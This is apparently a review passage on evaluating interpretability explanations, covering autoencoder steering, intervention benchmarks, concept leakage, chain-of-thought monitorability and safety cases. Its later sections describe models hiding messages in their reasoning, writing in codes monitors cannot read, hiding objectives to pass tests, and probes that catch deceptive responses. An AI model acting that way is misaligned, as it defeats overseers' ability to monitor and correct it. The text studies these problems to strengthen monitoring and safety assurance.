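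For the SSAEs, the additive result is nearly guaranteed. The researchers trained them on the final layer, where the probes also read the concepts. Because the decoder and the probes are both linear, the effects of two changes made there must add together. The result is more informative for the other autoencoders, which changed a middle layer.

### Why the prediction failed

Disentanglement describes when a unit is active, while steering depends on what the unit adds to the model's activations and how later layers respond. A unit can be active only for sentences about science and still add something that later layers process as partly positive.

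Mueller and colleagues also repeated the experiment to check whether they had steered the wrong units. This time they chose units by gradient attribution, which estimates how much a unit contributes to the probe's output. The effects were generally much larger, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower.

The study used artificial sentences, four simple concepts and two small models. Mueller and colleagues designed it to show why steering can fail, not to estimate how often it fails in practice. Five times a unit's highest activation is also far outside its normal range, which may have caused some of the side effects. Even with these limits, one clear failure is enough to show that a high disentanglement score doesn't guarantee selective steering.

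### Detecting a concept and controlling it

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) separate two roles a unit can have. Input features detect something in the text, and output features change what the model writes. The researchers sampled 100 units from every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B and gave each two scores, both based on the 20 words that the unit's output direction most favors.

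The input score is the share of the unit's most strongly activating words that are on this list. For the output score, the researchers strongly boost the unit after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how likely the model is to continue with a word from the list.

Few units had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. One unit in layer 8 detected the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Boosting it moderately did little, and boosting it strongly made the model repeat "school". A unit in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and boosting it produced fluent text about hair.

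A few hybrid units scored high on both but could have odd effects. For example, boosting a unit for "contact" made the model write repeatedly about "lenses".

MIG and DCI measure how a unit relates to concepts in the input, so they can favor a detector that is useless for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly reports that picking the units with the highest scores on other statistical measures was not the best way to steer across several tasks and steering methods.

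Arad and colleagues report that discarding units with low output scores makes steering two to three times better on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. In layer 20 of the 9B model, the score rose to 0.55, compared with 0.19 in AxBench's own results. But when they repeated the test without discarding any units, they got 0.29, so the selection accounts for a factor of about 1.9. In layer 31, the same comparison gives a factor of only 1.2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in AxBench's results, well above the steering scores.

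### The same unit in different contexts

Even a unit that clearly affects the output may not affect it consistently. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same unit in up to 64 contexts and checked whether the resulting changes in the model's scores for every possible next word pointed in the same direction.

The units came from three types of autoencoder for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Some were involved in recalling facts, such as which country a city is in. Others were active when the model had to copy a word, apply a rule or translate from examples in the prompt.

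Removing these task-related units together could greatly reduce accuracy. In one task, the model had to find the label that the prompt assigned to certain words. On questions the model had answered correctly before the removal, removing nine such units reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active units left it at 93.6% on average.

Yet only 3 of 239 task-related units had a consistent direction of effect. This makes sense for copying, because a unit that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to favor different words each time. Units for factual recall seemed more likely to have a fixed effect, but a consistent direction was just as rare:

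| Autoencoder | Factual units with enough data | One consistent direction | Some simpler structure, usually in several directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
| Top-K | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
| Matryoshka Batch Top-K | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |

The decoder always writes a unit's contribution in the same direction, but later layers process it together with the rest of the prompt, so its effect on the output can vary between prompts. A single mutual information value for the unit would average over these differences.

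The exact counts depend on strict thresholds, and 159 of the 239 task-related units fitted none of the patterns that Hoang and colleagues defined. The test also considers the whole vocabulary, so a unit might affect one particular word reliably even if its other effects vary.

### What a probe can read and what the model can use

A high informativeness score also doesn't guarantee that the model's later layers can use the reconstructed activations. Researchers train a new probe for each representation, but the later layers keep their existing weights. Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs the activations perfectly except that it rotates them. A linear probe trained on the rotated activations can predict every concept as well as before, but the later layers' weights are still fitted to the original axes, so those layers may produce nonsense.

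*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) shows that two autoencoders with the same reconstruction error and sparsity can also differ in the information they preserve for linear probes. Deshpande therefore added a training objective that encourages probes trained on the reconstructed activations to make the same predictions as probes trained on the originals.

In three paired runs on GPT-2 small, this reduced the difference between the probes' predictions by 10.6% to 11.4%, with almost no change in rebuilding error. When Deshpande put the rebuilt activations back into the model, its predictions on ordinary web text were also slightly closer to the original model's. But on sentences like the one about Mary and John, accuracy was 0.88 to 2.39 percentage points lower than with the standard autoencoder. The experiment covered only one layer of a small model, but it shows that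 activations can become easier for new probes to read while becoming less useful to the model on a particular task.

### Testing causes directly

The alternative is to make interventions part of the score. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that explain a model's internal workings, do this by swapping values between two inputs. Suppose a researcher thinks that certain features of a model record whether to carry a 1 in addition. The test has four steps:

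1. Run the model on "30+47=", where there is nothing to carry, and save the values of those features.
2. Run it on "17+25=", where there is a 1 to carry, but replace the features with the saved values.
3. Work out what the explanation predicts. Without the carried 1, the answer should be 32 instead of 42.
4. Check whether the model's answer is 32.

The score is the share of input pairs for which the prediction is right. A swap uses values that the model really produces, unlike boosting a unit to five times its maximum, although the combination of values may be new.

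The test gives the right result for both examples from the start of this section. Swapping a coin's value in the exclusive-or network changes the output exactly as predicted. Swapping the unused copy never changes the output, so the prediction is right only when both inputs have the same coin result, which is half the time. A score of 50% can therefore mean that the features have no effect on the output.

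The benchmark compares several ways of finding the features. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains directions in the activations to do well on this test. The other methods in the table either swap a learned selection of neurons or autoencoder units, or swap all the activations at one position. The figures are percentages for the best layer.

| Method | City's continent (Gemma-2 2B) | Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question (Gemma-2 2B) | Carrying a 1 (Llama-3.1 8B) |
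|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 | 93 | 65 |
| Selected neurons | 71 | 84 | 58 |
| Selected autoencoder units | 72 | 65 | 55 |
| All activations | 62 | 77 | 45 |

Autoencoder units were generally no better than ordinary neurons, even though researchers train autoencoders to find more meaningful units. Half of the questions about cities ask about an attribute other than the one being changed, such as the language, so the answer should stay the same. Features that do nothing would therefore score about 50%, and 72% is only about 22 points higher.

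*MIB* also tests circuits, by replacing everything outside a circuit with values from another input and measuring how far the circuit's behavior is from the full model's. A score of 0 is best, and random circuits scored about 0.7. A method that estimates the effects of interventions scored between 0.00 and 0.22 across 11 combinations of model and task. A method that uses only the similarity of activations in connected parts of the model scored between 0.22 and 0.83, and did worse than random circuits in three cases. The similarity method relies on recorded values, a limitation it shares with information scores.

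### What swapping values leaves open

A flexible enough search can itself produce a high score. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a competition based on *MIB* in which new nonlinear methods beat DAS. For the variable representing a city's country in Llama-3.1, the average score across layers rose from 58% to 70%. But they warn that such methods may be able to find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't contain. In that case, the search would have learned the variable instead of finding it in the model, much as a powerful probe can learn a task. They call for additional controls to rule this out.

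Failure is also ambiguous. The methods found only faint signs of a carried 1 in Llama-3.1 and none above chance in Gemma-2. The models may add in some other way, or store the carried 1 in a form these methods can't find. And an explanation that passes may not be the only one that does, since Méloux and colleagues found two algorithms that both passed a test of this kind perfectly on the same network.

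Researchers also have to propose the variable before they can test it, and the result covers only the kinds of inputs they test. *MIB* excludes every pair of inputs in which the model answers either one incorrectly. A perfect score on its tests of variables would therefore show how the model gets answers right, but not what happens inside it when it makes a mistake.

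## Can an explanation score well without being understandable?

An explanation can predict a model's output perfectly, and even pass tests that swap values inside the model, without helping anyone understand the model. The extreme case is an explanation that just copies the model's activations or weights. Suppose someone asks why a network gave an answer and receives a printout of every activation in a middle layer. The later layers compute the answer from those activations, so the printout determines the answer and has an output completeness of 1. A copy of the weights predicts the output for every input and the result of every intervention.

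Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers already have this complete knowledge of every network they study and still don't understand how the networks work. They describe an explanation as a compression that helps people understand something, and note that a zip file compresses data without making it clearer. They also define a stricter kind of faithfulness, which requires each step of an explanation to match the model's activations at the corresponding layer, but a copy of the model meets that standard perfectly too.

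The copy is useless because it is too long for a person to read. Suzuki and Wang (2026) calculate in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that a small language model with 7 billion parameters takes up 56 billion bits at 8 bits per parameter. A person reading day and night at normal speed would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the weights would take about 14 years.

A completeness score therefore needs to be paired with a measure of size or ease of use. Size alone is not enough, because the shortest complete explanation of a single decision is the decision itself. For example, "The model said yes" takes one bit and predicts a "yes" without error.

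### How short can a complete explanation be?

Suzuki and Wang prove a limit on the length of a completely faithful explanation, by which they mean a text from which a fixed program can calculate the probability of every possible output as precisely as anyone wants. Let ℓ be the length of the explanation in bits and Q(y | x) the probability that the model gives output y for input x. C(y | x), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. Then

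ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) − log₂ Q(y | x) ≥ C(y | x) + c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the input or the output.

The reasoning is short. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate Q, and anyone who knows Q can specify y with a code of about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits. The explanation and the code together therefore amount to a program that produces y from x, and no such program can be shorter than the shortest one. (The logarithmic term pays for marking where the explanation ends.)

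A good model gives the right answer a high probability, so −log₂ Q is small and the explanation must supply nearly all of C(y | x). Suzuki and Wang conclude that a complex environment, good performance, complete faithfulness and a human-readable explanation can't all occur together. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness.

The minimum length the theorem sets for an explanation depends on what the explanation has to cover. If a model has memorized the random ten-digit phone numbers of a million people, the minimum for one person's number is about 33 bits, the information in the number itself, and stating the number meets it. In general, C(y | x) is never much larger than the length of y, because a program can contain y. For a single input, the theorem therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the output, and for a yes-or-no output the minimum is close to zero.

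The limit becomes severe when one explanation must cover many inputs. If we treat the million questions as a single long input, the answers contain 33 million bits, which would take about three days of nonstop reading. Randomness in the output doesn't add to the amount to read. A model that simulates 100 fair coin tosses gives each sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the term −log₂ Q already accounts for the 100 bits, and "it simulates fair coin tosses" is a complete explanation.

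Suzuki and Wang leave approximate explanations to future work, but their theorem still applies indirectly, because an approximate explanation is a completely faithful explanation of some simpler model. If the explanation is shorter than the limit, the information it leaves out must make its predictions worse. For the phone numbers, an explanation that lists half of them removes half of the uncertainty, and removing 99% takes 99% of the list. If 90% of the numbers followed a rule, one sentence would be enough to predict those. How accurate a short explanation can be therefore depends on how regular the model's behavior is, and nobody can calculate that from the theorem, because Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable. Suzuki and Wang only hypothesize that tasks such as writing text are too complex for a short program, since text generation worked poorly before models became large.

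The example also shows that a completeness score has little to do with understanding. "The model looks up the person in a memorized list" is the same sentence for every input, so it carries no information about any particular number and scores 0. But a reader can still learn something useful from it, for example that the model can't know the number of anyone who isn't on the list.

A short explanation can also be hard to use, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. "It plays the move that perfect play requires" would be a short and exact explanation of a flawless chess program, but nobody could use it to predict the next move.

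### Concept values that carry extra information

A concept bottleneck model has a short, readable explanation built in, but even this may not avoid these problems. One network turns the input into a value for each concept on a list, and a second network, the head, calculates the output from those values alone, so the values always have an output completeness of 1. But a value such as 0.73 can carry information that the concept's name doesn't cover. Researchers call this leakage.

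*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from a biopsy. One of its concepts is the tumor's grade, meaning how aggressive it looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the model's concepts. Suppose the model learns to give low-grade tumors a value of 0.1, high-grade tumors that haven't spread 0.73, and high-grade tumors that have spread 0.91. A doctor correctly reads both 0.73 and 0.91 as "high grade", but the head, the part of the model that chooses a treatment from the concept values, can recommend a different treatment for each. A doctor who corrects the grade value by hand also unknowingly changes the information it carries about spread.

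Parisini and colleagues measure this by comparing the predicted value ĉ of a concept with its true label c:

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)).

CTL stands for concepts-task leakage, and y is the output the model has to learn. Suppose half of all tumors are high-grade, half have spread, the two are independent, and only high-grade tumors that have spread need a certain drug. The need for the drug has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The true grade provides 0.31 of those bits and the model's predicted value for grade provides all 0.81, so 0.5 bits leak and CTL is 0.5/0.81, or 0.62. A companion score, interconcept leakage, makes a similar comparison for pairs of concepts.

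Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead measure what all the predicted values together add to all the true concepts:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

This also gives 0.5 bits for the tumors, but the two measures can disagree. If the true concepts already determine the output, the second measure is 0, even if the value for one concept also reveals another. The scores of Parisini and colleagues can detect that leak, but they use only one or two values at a time, so they miss information that several values reveal only in combination, just as MIG misses disguised copies. A badly learned concept can also keep CTL from detecting a leak, because the bits the value has lost cancel out the bits it has gained.

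Leakage may not show up at all in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of colored shapes, changing only how much weight the training gave to the concept labels. Both models predicted every concept and output correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted values with the true concepts, the model trained with more weight on the labels kept its accuracy. The other model's accuracy fell 67 percentage points short of that of a head trained on the true concepts.

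The correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight test settings. It was lowest for images of skin lesions, the study's only medical data, where CTL accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the shortfall. A low CTL is therefore weak evidence that doctors could safely correct such a model's concepts.

Leakage also hides the fact that a list of concepts is incomplete. When Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from the lists, a head trained on the remaining concepts' true labels could reach only 66% to 84% accuracy. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, because the models stored the missing information in the concepts that were left. The researchers therefore advise testing, before training the model, whether the true labels predict the output. Some newer designs represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single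 value, which leaves even more room for leakage. On photographs of birds, one such design kept essentially the same accuracy after researchers removed up to 90% of its concepts.

Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure on artificial data in which they controlled how many features could leak. They trained one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true and predicted concepts, then used the difference in losses to estimate leakage. The estimate fell as it should when fewer features could leak, most reliably with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. Random forests often produced impossible negative estimates. They checked only whether the estimate moved in the right direction, not whether the number of bits was correct, so the experiments can't support a claim that a model leaks less than a stated amount.

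### Closing the leak

Rounding each value to 0 or 1 reduces leakage but doesn't always eliminate it. Parisini and colleagues found practically no leakage in models that used rounded values and trained the two networks separately, but Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work in which rounded values still leaked, though less. For example, if the two networks train together, the model can learn to get a concept wrong in particular cases that the head has learned to recognize.

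In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that the usual training makes each unit contain its concept but doesn't make it exclude anything else. Their version also penalizes any information in the unit about the input that the concept's label doesn't explain. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the unit toward 3 when the concept is present and toward −3 when it is absent, so that the unit's exact value carries no information beyond whether the concept is present.

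They then measured the share of uncertainty about properties missing from the concept list that the units could remove, beyond what the true concepts reveal. The table compares a standard model with theirs at the strongest penalty, with all figures in percentages.

| Images | Leakage, standard | Leakage, with penalty | Task accuracy, standard | Task accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on a robot arm | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
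| Colored shapes in a room | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday photographs) | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| Animals | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

In the second row, the task was to name an object's shape, and the concepts covered only its color and size. The standard model was right every time, so it must have relied almost entirely on leaked information. Removing the leak lowered its accuracy by 70 percentage points, which is roughly how much of its performance the concepts did not explain. Concept accuracy barely changed in any row.

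The penalty worked well on simple generated scenes but left most of the leakage in the everyday photographs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is difficult to remove completely from more varied data. Anyone relying on such a model would still have to measure the remaining leakage.

### Texts that restate the answer

Written explanations can leak the answer more simply, by stating it. Asked whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, a model might explain that he is a person and that people can ride horses, or it might just write "The answer is True". The second text explains nothing, but it contains all the information about the answer.

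Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) tried to subtract this kind of information in *REV*. They combine each question and answer into a single baseline sentence, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator". An explanation's score is the usable information (V-information) about the answer that it adds to this baseline.

REV uses two trained models, as in conditional probing. One predicts the answer from the baseline alone, and the other from the baseline and the explanation. On multiple-choice questions that require common sense, human-written explanations had the highest REV and the baseline sentences had low REV. Two older scores, which measure how much an explanation improves accuracy, were high for the baseline sentences too. A positive REV doesn't mean the answer is right, because a text can add new information that supports a wrong answer.

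Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, found that the subtraction fails on true-or-false questions. The table shows three scores for different explanations of the same answers. The first score is the usable information the explanation adds to the question, without any correction. When true and false are equally likely, the answer contains 0.69 nats of information.

| Explanation | No correction | REV | RORA |
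|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts collected by people | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts, plus a statement of the answer | 0.673 | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer combined into a sentence | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| A statement of the answer alone | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.038 |

The baseline sentence already reveals most of the answer, so a good explanation can add little. A plain "True" still gets a positive REV, probably because it is easier for the evaluating model to read than the baseline sentence. The two differ by 0.168 in the first column, close to the REV of 0.147.

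RORA removes leaks in three steps. First, a small model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and the words it relies on most are treated as possible leaks. Second, a language model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. Third, the evaluating model trains on all the versions with a penalty that pushes it to ignore whatever differs between them. The score is how much information the explanation still adds to the question.

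Adding a statement of the answer to the relevant facts barely changes their RORA score. RORA also ranked explanations from four language models in the same order as human judges, while REV ranked GPT-4's explanations below those of a much weaker model. For individual explanations, the correlation with human ratings was 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV.

Some leakage remains, since a bare statement of the answer still scores a third as much as the relevant facts. On multiple-choice questions, the combined sentences scored 0.325, not far below the 0.398 for one set of explanations written by people. With a correlation of 0.36, RORA accounts for only about 13% of the variation in human ratings.

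There may be no clean way to separate reasoning from hints that give away the answer. "People can ride horses" almost settles the question about Chuck Norris, and a good argument always makes its conclusion easier to guess. RORA treats as hints only what a small model can pick up, so a subtle hint may pass as reasoning. Jiang and colleagues also note that the score doesn't check whether an explanation is factually true. And because the score compares the text with the answer without looking inside the model, the model could have reached its answer in some other way even when the explanation scores very well.

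### Reasoning that a monitor has to read

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model, called a monitor, can read it for signs of trouble. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, study how much information this requires. Let X be the prompt, Z the written reasoning, O the output and Y a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor sees X and Z and has to predict Y. If δ is the accuracy that the best possible monitor gains by reading the reasoning as well as the prompt, then

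0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)),

with the information in nats. If the reasoning provides 0.01 nats about cheating, it can improve accuracy by at most 14 percentage points. For a yes-or-no property, the bound rules nothing out above 0.125 nats (0.18 bits), because no monitor can gain more than 50 points over guessing the more common answer. If the reasoning is blank, the information is 0 and so is the gain.

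Reasoning that says a lot about the output may still say nothing about the property that matters. Anwar and colleagues prove that

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

The left side is the total information that the reasoning provides about the output, and only the first term on the right helps the monitor. Suppose a program involves 50 bits of choices about names and layout, plus one bit for whether it cheats. Reasoning that reveals all the names and layout but not whether the program cheats has an output completeness of 50/51, or 0.98, and is useless to the monitor. The monitor needs some information about the output, but no amount of it is sufficient.

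A monitor may be unable to use the right information even when the explanation contains it, for example if a model writes its reasoning in a code that the monitor can't read. Anwar and colleagues show that a real monitor's accuracy differs from that of the ideal one by at most √(2ε), where ε is no larger than the sum of the information gap and the elicitation error. The information gap measures how badly the monitor predicts the output from the reasoning. The elicitation error measures how badly it judges the property when it knows the output. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 1 percentage point requires an ε of at most 0.00005 nats, which would be very hard to verify for long outputs.

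A model that monitors its own reasoning has no information gap, because it predicts the output with exactly the probabilities that produce it. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that a model trained to hide messages in its reasoning was its own best monitor. But the elicitation error remains, because a copy of the model may be able to decode the hidden message and still misclassify it.

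## Can these scores support a claim that a model is safe?

A company that wants to release a model may have to write a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the method has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their policies for advanced models, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024.

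A safety case divides a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each one. Suppose a company wants a model to write and run code with little supervision. It might argue that the model isn't capable of a serious cyberattack, that monitoring would stop one, or that the model has no tendency to attempt one. Ordinary tests can support the claims about capability and monitoring. Evidence about the model's internals matters most for the claim about its tendencies, because a model that hides a dangerous tendency can pass ordinary tests.

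Feakins and colleagues criticize the AI versions for concentrating on finished models. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because its test flights don't crash. By that standard, a completeness score for a finished model is minor evidence at best, since it doesn't measure what the developer did to make the model safe.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that writing a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but that time pressure and AI-generated documents have weakened that link. They propose that the person who approves a release should have to show that they can explain, predict, challenge and revise the argument, and should list what they don't understand. They worked out such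 tests for a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried them on decision-makers. An information score can't replace these tests because it measures what an explanation contains, not whether anyone has understood it.

### The case for looking inside

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the main argument for relying on an understanding of a model's internals. A misaligned model, one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, may behave well to pass their tests. But the internal algorithms behind honest and deceptive behavior should differ, so someone able to read them could tell the two apart.

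There is some evidence that this can work. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites a blind exercise in which teams with interpretability tools were much better at uncovering a model's hidden objectives than a team without access to the data. The difference in access makes it hard to tell how much the tools contributed. The paper also cites a study in which linear probes caught 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

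Those are good results for a monitor, but they don't guarantee that the model is safe. If 1 response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses include 100 deceptive ones. The probe would miss up to five of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

The most ambitious proposal, enumerative safety, is for researchers to break a model down into all of its features, inspect every one, and confirm that none is dangerous. The safety argument would then cover untested conditions, because a model without dangerous features would have none to activate in a new situation.

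The argument holds only if the researchers have interpreted every feature correctly and their method has missed none. Both are hard to establish. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations imperfectly, so a dangerous feature could be in the part it fails to rebuild. A concept can also be spread across units that look harmless individually. In the earlier example of a network that stores coin A in one unit and whether the coins differ in another, an inspector would find no unit for coin B, even though the two units together determine B.

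Even with an accurate list of a model's concepts, it may be hard to pick out the malicious ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that advanced chat models probably have many concepts related to users' beliefs and how to affect them, most of which will be harmless or useful. The paper concludes that enumerative safety would be exciting but is "likely unachievable with current techniques".

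The same document ranks evidence by how much confidence it gives. Methods based only on correlations, such as probing, give little, and tests that change the model's internals give more. Analysis of the weights can give a lot, but researchers have managed it only in toy language models. For a safety case that relies on understanding, interpretability as a whole "seems very far from achieving the level of confidence required". Information scores are calculated from recorded values, so they belong with the methods that give the least confidence.

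Low-confidence evidence is still useful for finding problems. The document cites a study in which highlighting the most influential words cut by 35% the time people needed to find inputs that made a model fail. A misleading highlight wastes some time in such a search, but in a safety case it could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

### Five kinds of claim

Whether a score can support a safety case depends on the claim. The table lists five kinds of claim, from easiest to hardest to support.

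| Claim | Score that bears on it | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| One method captures more than another | Any of the scores, calculated identically for both methods | The same inputs, number of units and probe; several random seeds |
| The explanation covers the tested inputs | Output completeness | Comparison with the model's own output on new inputs of the same kind |
| A given concept is present | Informativeness, or V-information with a fixed family of predictors | A comparison with shuffled labels; an intervention, to show that the model uses the concept |
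| A dangerous mechanism is absent | None | A complete search, or a proof that covers every input |
| Behavior will hold in new conditions | None | A limit on how much conditions can change, or a proof that covers them |

Comparisons are the easiest claims to support because many errors affect both methods equally and cancel out. A developer could reasonably use output completeness to choose between two autoencoders for a monitor. But even if one scores 0.98 and the other 0.95, the better one is still inadequate if neither has a unit for the behavior the monitor is supposed to catch.

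Counting correct predictions on test inputs can provide a certificate without any estimate of mutual information. If a reader correctly predicts the model's output from the explanation on 3,000 random inputs in a row, we can be 95% confident that the reader would be wrong on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs from the same source. Lowering the limit to 1 in a million takes about 3 million correct predictions in a row. Such a result supports a claim about how the model behaves on average, but provides little evidence about behavior rarer than the limit.

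A successful probe is good evidence that a concept is present, but finding a concept can count against safety. Suppose a probe can be used to predict, from a model's activations, whether the model is being tested or used by a customer. That would weaken a safety case, because the model might behave differently in the two situations. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to change the activations and see whether the behavior changes.

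No score is enough to show that a dangerous mechanism is absent. As earlier sections explained, output completeness barely changes when an explanation misses rare behavior, and DCI scores can approach 1 even when a network drops most of the labeled concepts. A low informativeness score doesn't rule out a dangerous mechanism either, because the probe may have failed to read information that later layers can use.

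*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, gives a hypothetical example in which researchers examine 30% of a model's computations and report that they found no circuit for deception. Such a circuit could still be in the other 70%. A team that inspects the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behavior could also miss one with a harmless-sounding description. The survey recommends that researchers state which part of the model they searched and with what tools, and claim only that they found nothing there.

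An output completeness score of 0.99 means that the explanation removes 99% of the uncertainty about the output. The score can easily be mistaken for the share of the computation that someone has examined. However, a model's answer may be easy to predict from one small circuit, while the rest of the network does things that seldom affect that answer.

Claims about new conditions need an assumption about how much the inputs can change, because the error can grow as fast as rare inputs become common. Knowing which features a model has doesn't solve this problem, because high disentanglement failed to predict the side effects of steering. Barez and colleagues also warn that interpretability tools can fail silently. A steering method that worked in tests may stop controlling the model in deployment without any error message.

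### Would another analyst find the same mechanism?

A safety case has to convince people who didn't write it, so another competent analyst should be able to reach a compatible conclusion. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether circuits meet this standard. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic, and a circuit might seem good evidence of that logic.

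Mahale used the task about Mary and John, one of the most studied tasks, in GPT-2 small. Before running the main experiment, he published a plan with seven choices an analyst has to make, including how to search for the circuit, what to put in place of the parts outside it, how to measure its performance and which prompts to use. Every option for these choices came from a published implementation.

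One of the search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the performance threshold. A fixed program turned the circuit from each of the other 7,561 combinations into a short statement for regulators about where in the model the behavior happens and how many components it involves. The program produced nine different statements.

Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behavior is in the early layers and spread over many components. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that it is in the late layers and in few components. Mahale proposes accepting evidence for an official filing only if at least 80%, 90% or 95% of defensible analyses agree, depending on how strict the regulator is, and the circuits failed at all three thresholds.

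The two circuits in a typical pair also used mostly different connections. Together they used many of the model's 32,491 connections, but only 4% of those they used were in both circuits. They also made different mistakes, so they weren't just different descriptions of one mechanism.

Standardizing the analysis helped less than one might expect:

| What all the analyses have in common | Pairs with different statements |
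|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The random seed, which selects the prompts | 73.1% |
| What replaces the parts outside the circuit | 70.1% |
| The measure of performance | 59.4% |
| The number of connections in the circuit | 27.5% |
| The number of connections, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The choice of performance measure had more influence than any other planned choice. All four measures are closely related to output completeness, because they assess how well a circuit reproduces the model's behavior or how much the behavior degrades without it. A provider who chooses among such scores is therefore also choosing, to some extent, which explanation to report.

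The headline figure probably overstates how much careful analysts would disagree. A third of the statements came from circuits with only 10 connections, which gave the right answer only about half the time, so a careful analyst would probably reject them. The largest circuits, with 5,000 or 10,000 connections, all led to the same statement within each size. But so did random circuits that large, because they involve nearly every component, so we can't learn anything about the model from that agreement.

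Circuits of equal size agreed more often than random ones, which gave different statements 42.3% of the time. They therefore contain information about the model, but not enough to give a consistent answer. Mahale tested one small model on one task and has not yet run a planned replication on a second model. Even if analysts agreed, that alone wouldn't support a claim that the model is safe, because they could all be using the same flawed method.

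### Claims that behavioral tests cannot verify

Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioral evidence can't support the most serious claims, so regulators may not be able to rely on it in place of such unstable evidence about internals. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents, and found that these increasingly call for evidence of properties such as the absence of hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model without one, so better tests of behavior can't distinguish the two.

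They consider behavioral tests enough to show that a model has a capability, or that its bias on a defined task is within some limit. They say that claims that a model has no hidden objective or doesn't deceive require evidence about its internals, but that interpretability isn't mature enough to verify those claims by itself.

They consider the objection that evidence about internals might be just as fragile, but look more convincing because it seems to explain causes. A probe can give the same result every time without measuring the property that matters for safety. They call this the strongest objection to their proposal, and respond by requiring three kinds of evidence:

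- A linear probe predicts from the model's activations whether a prompt calls for the safe behavior, such as refusing to help with a bioweapon.
- An intervention identifies components that the model needs for that behavior.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows that the relevant direction or circuit emerged during that training.

Under Seth and Sankarapu's proposal, an independent body would set minimum scores in advance, and an outside verifier would repeat each analysis in a secure computing environment. No single result would be decisive. If the results could not be reproduced, governments would ask developers to make narrower claims rather than accept weak evidence.

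Requiring three methods would make some errors less likely, but the methods aren't fully independent because they all depend on the same definition of the behavior and on similar examples. If the examples don't include the situation in which a model would help with a weapon, all three methods can give reassuring results.

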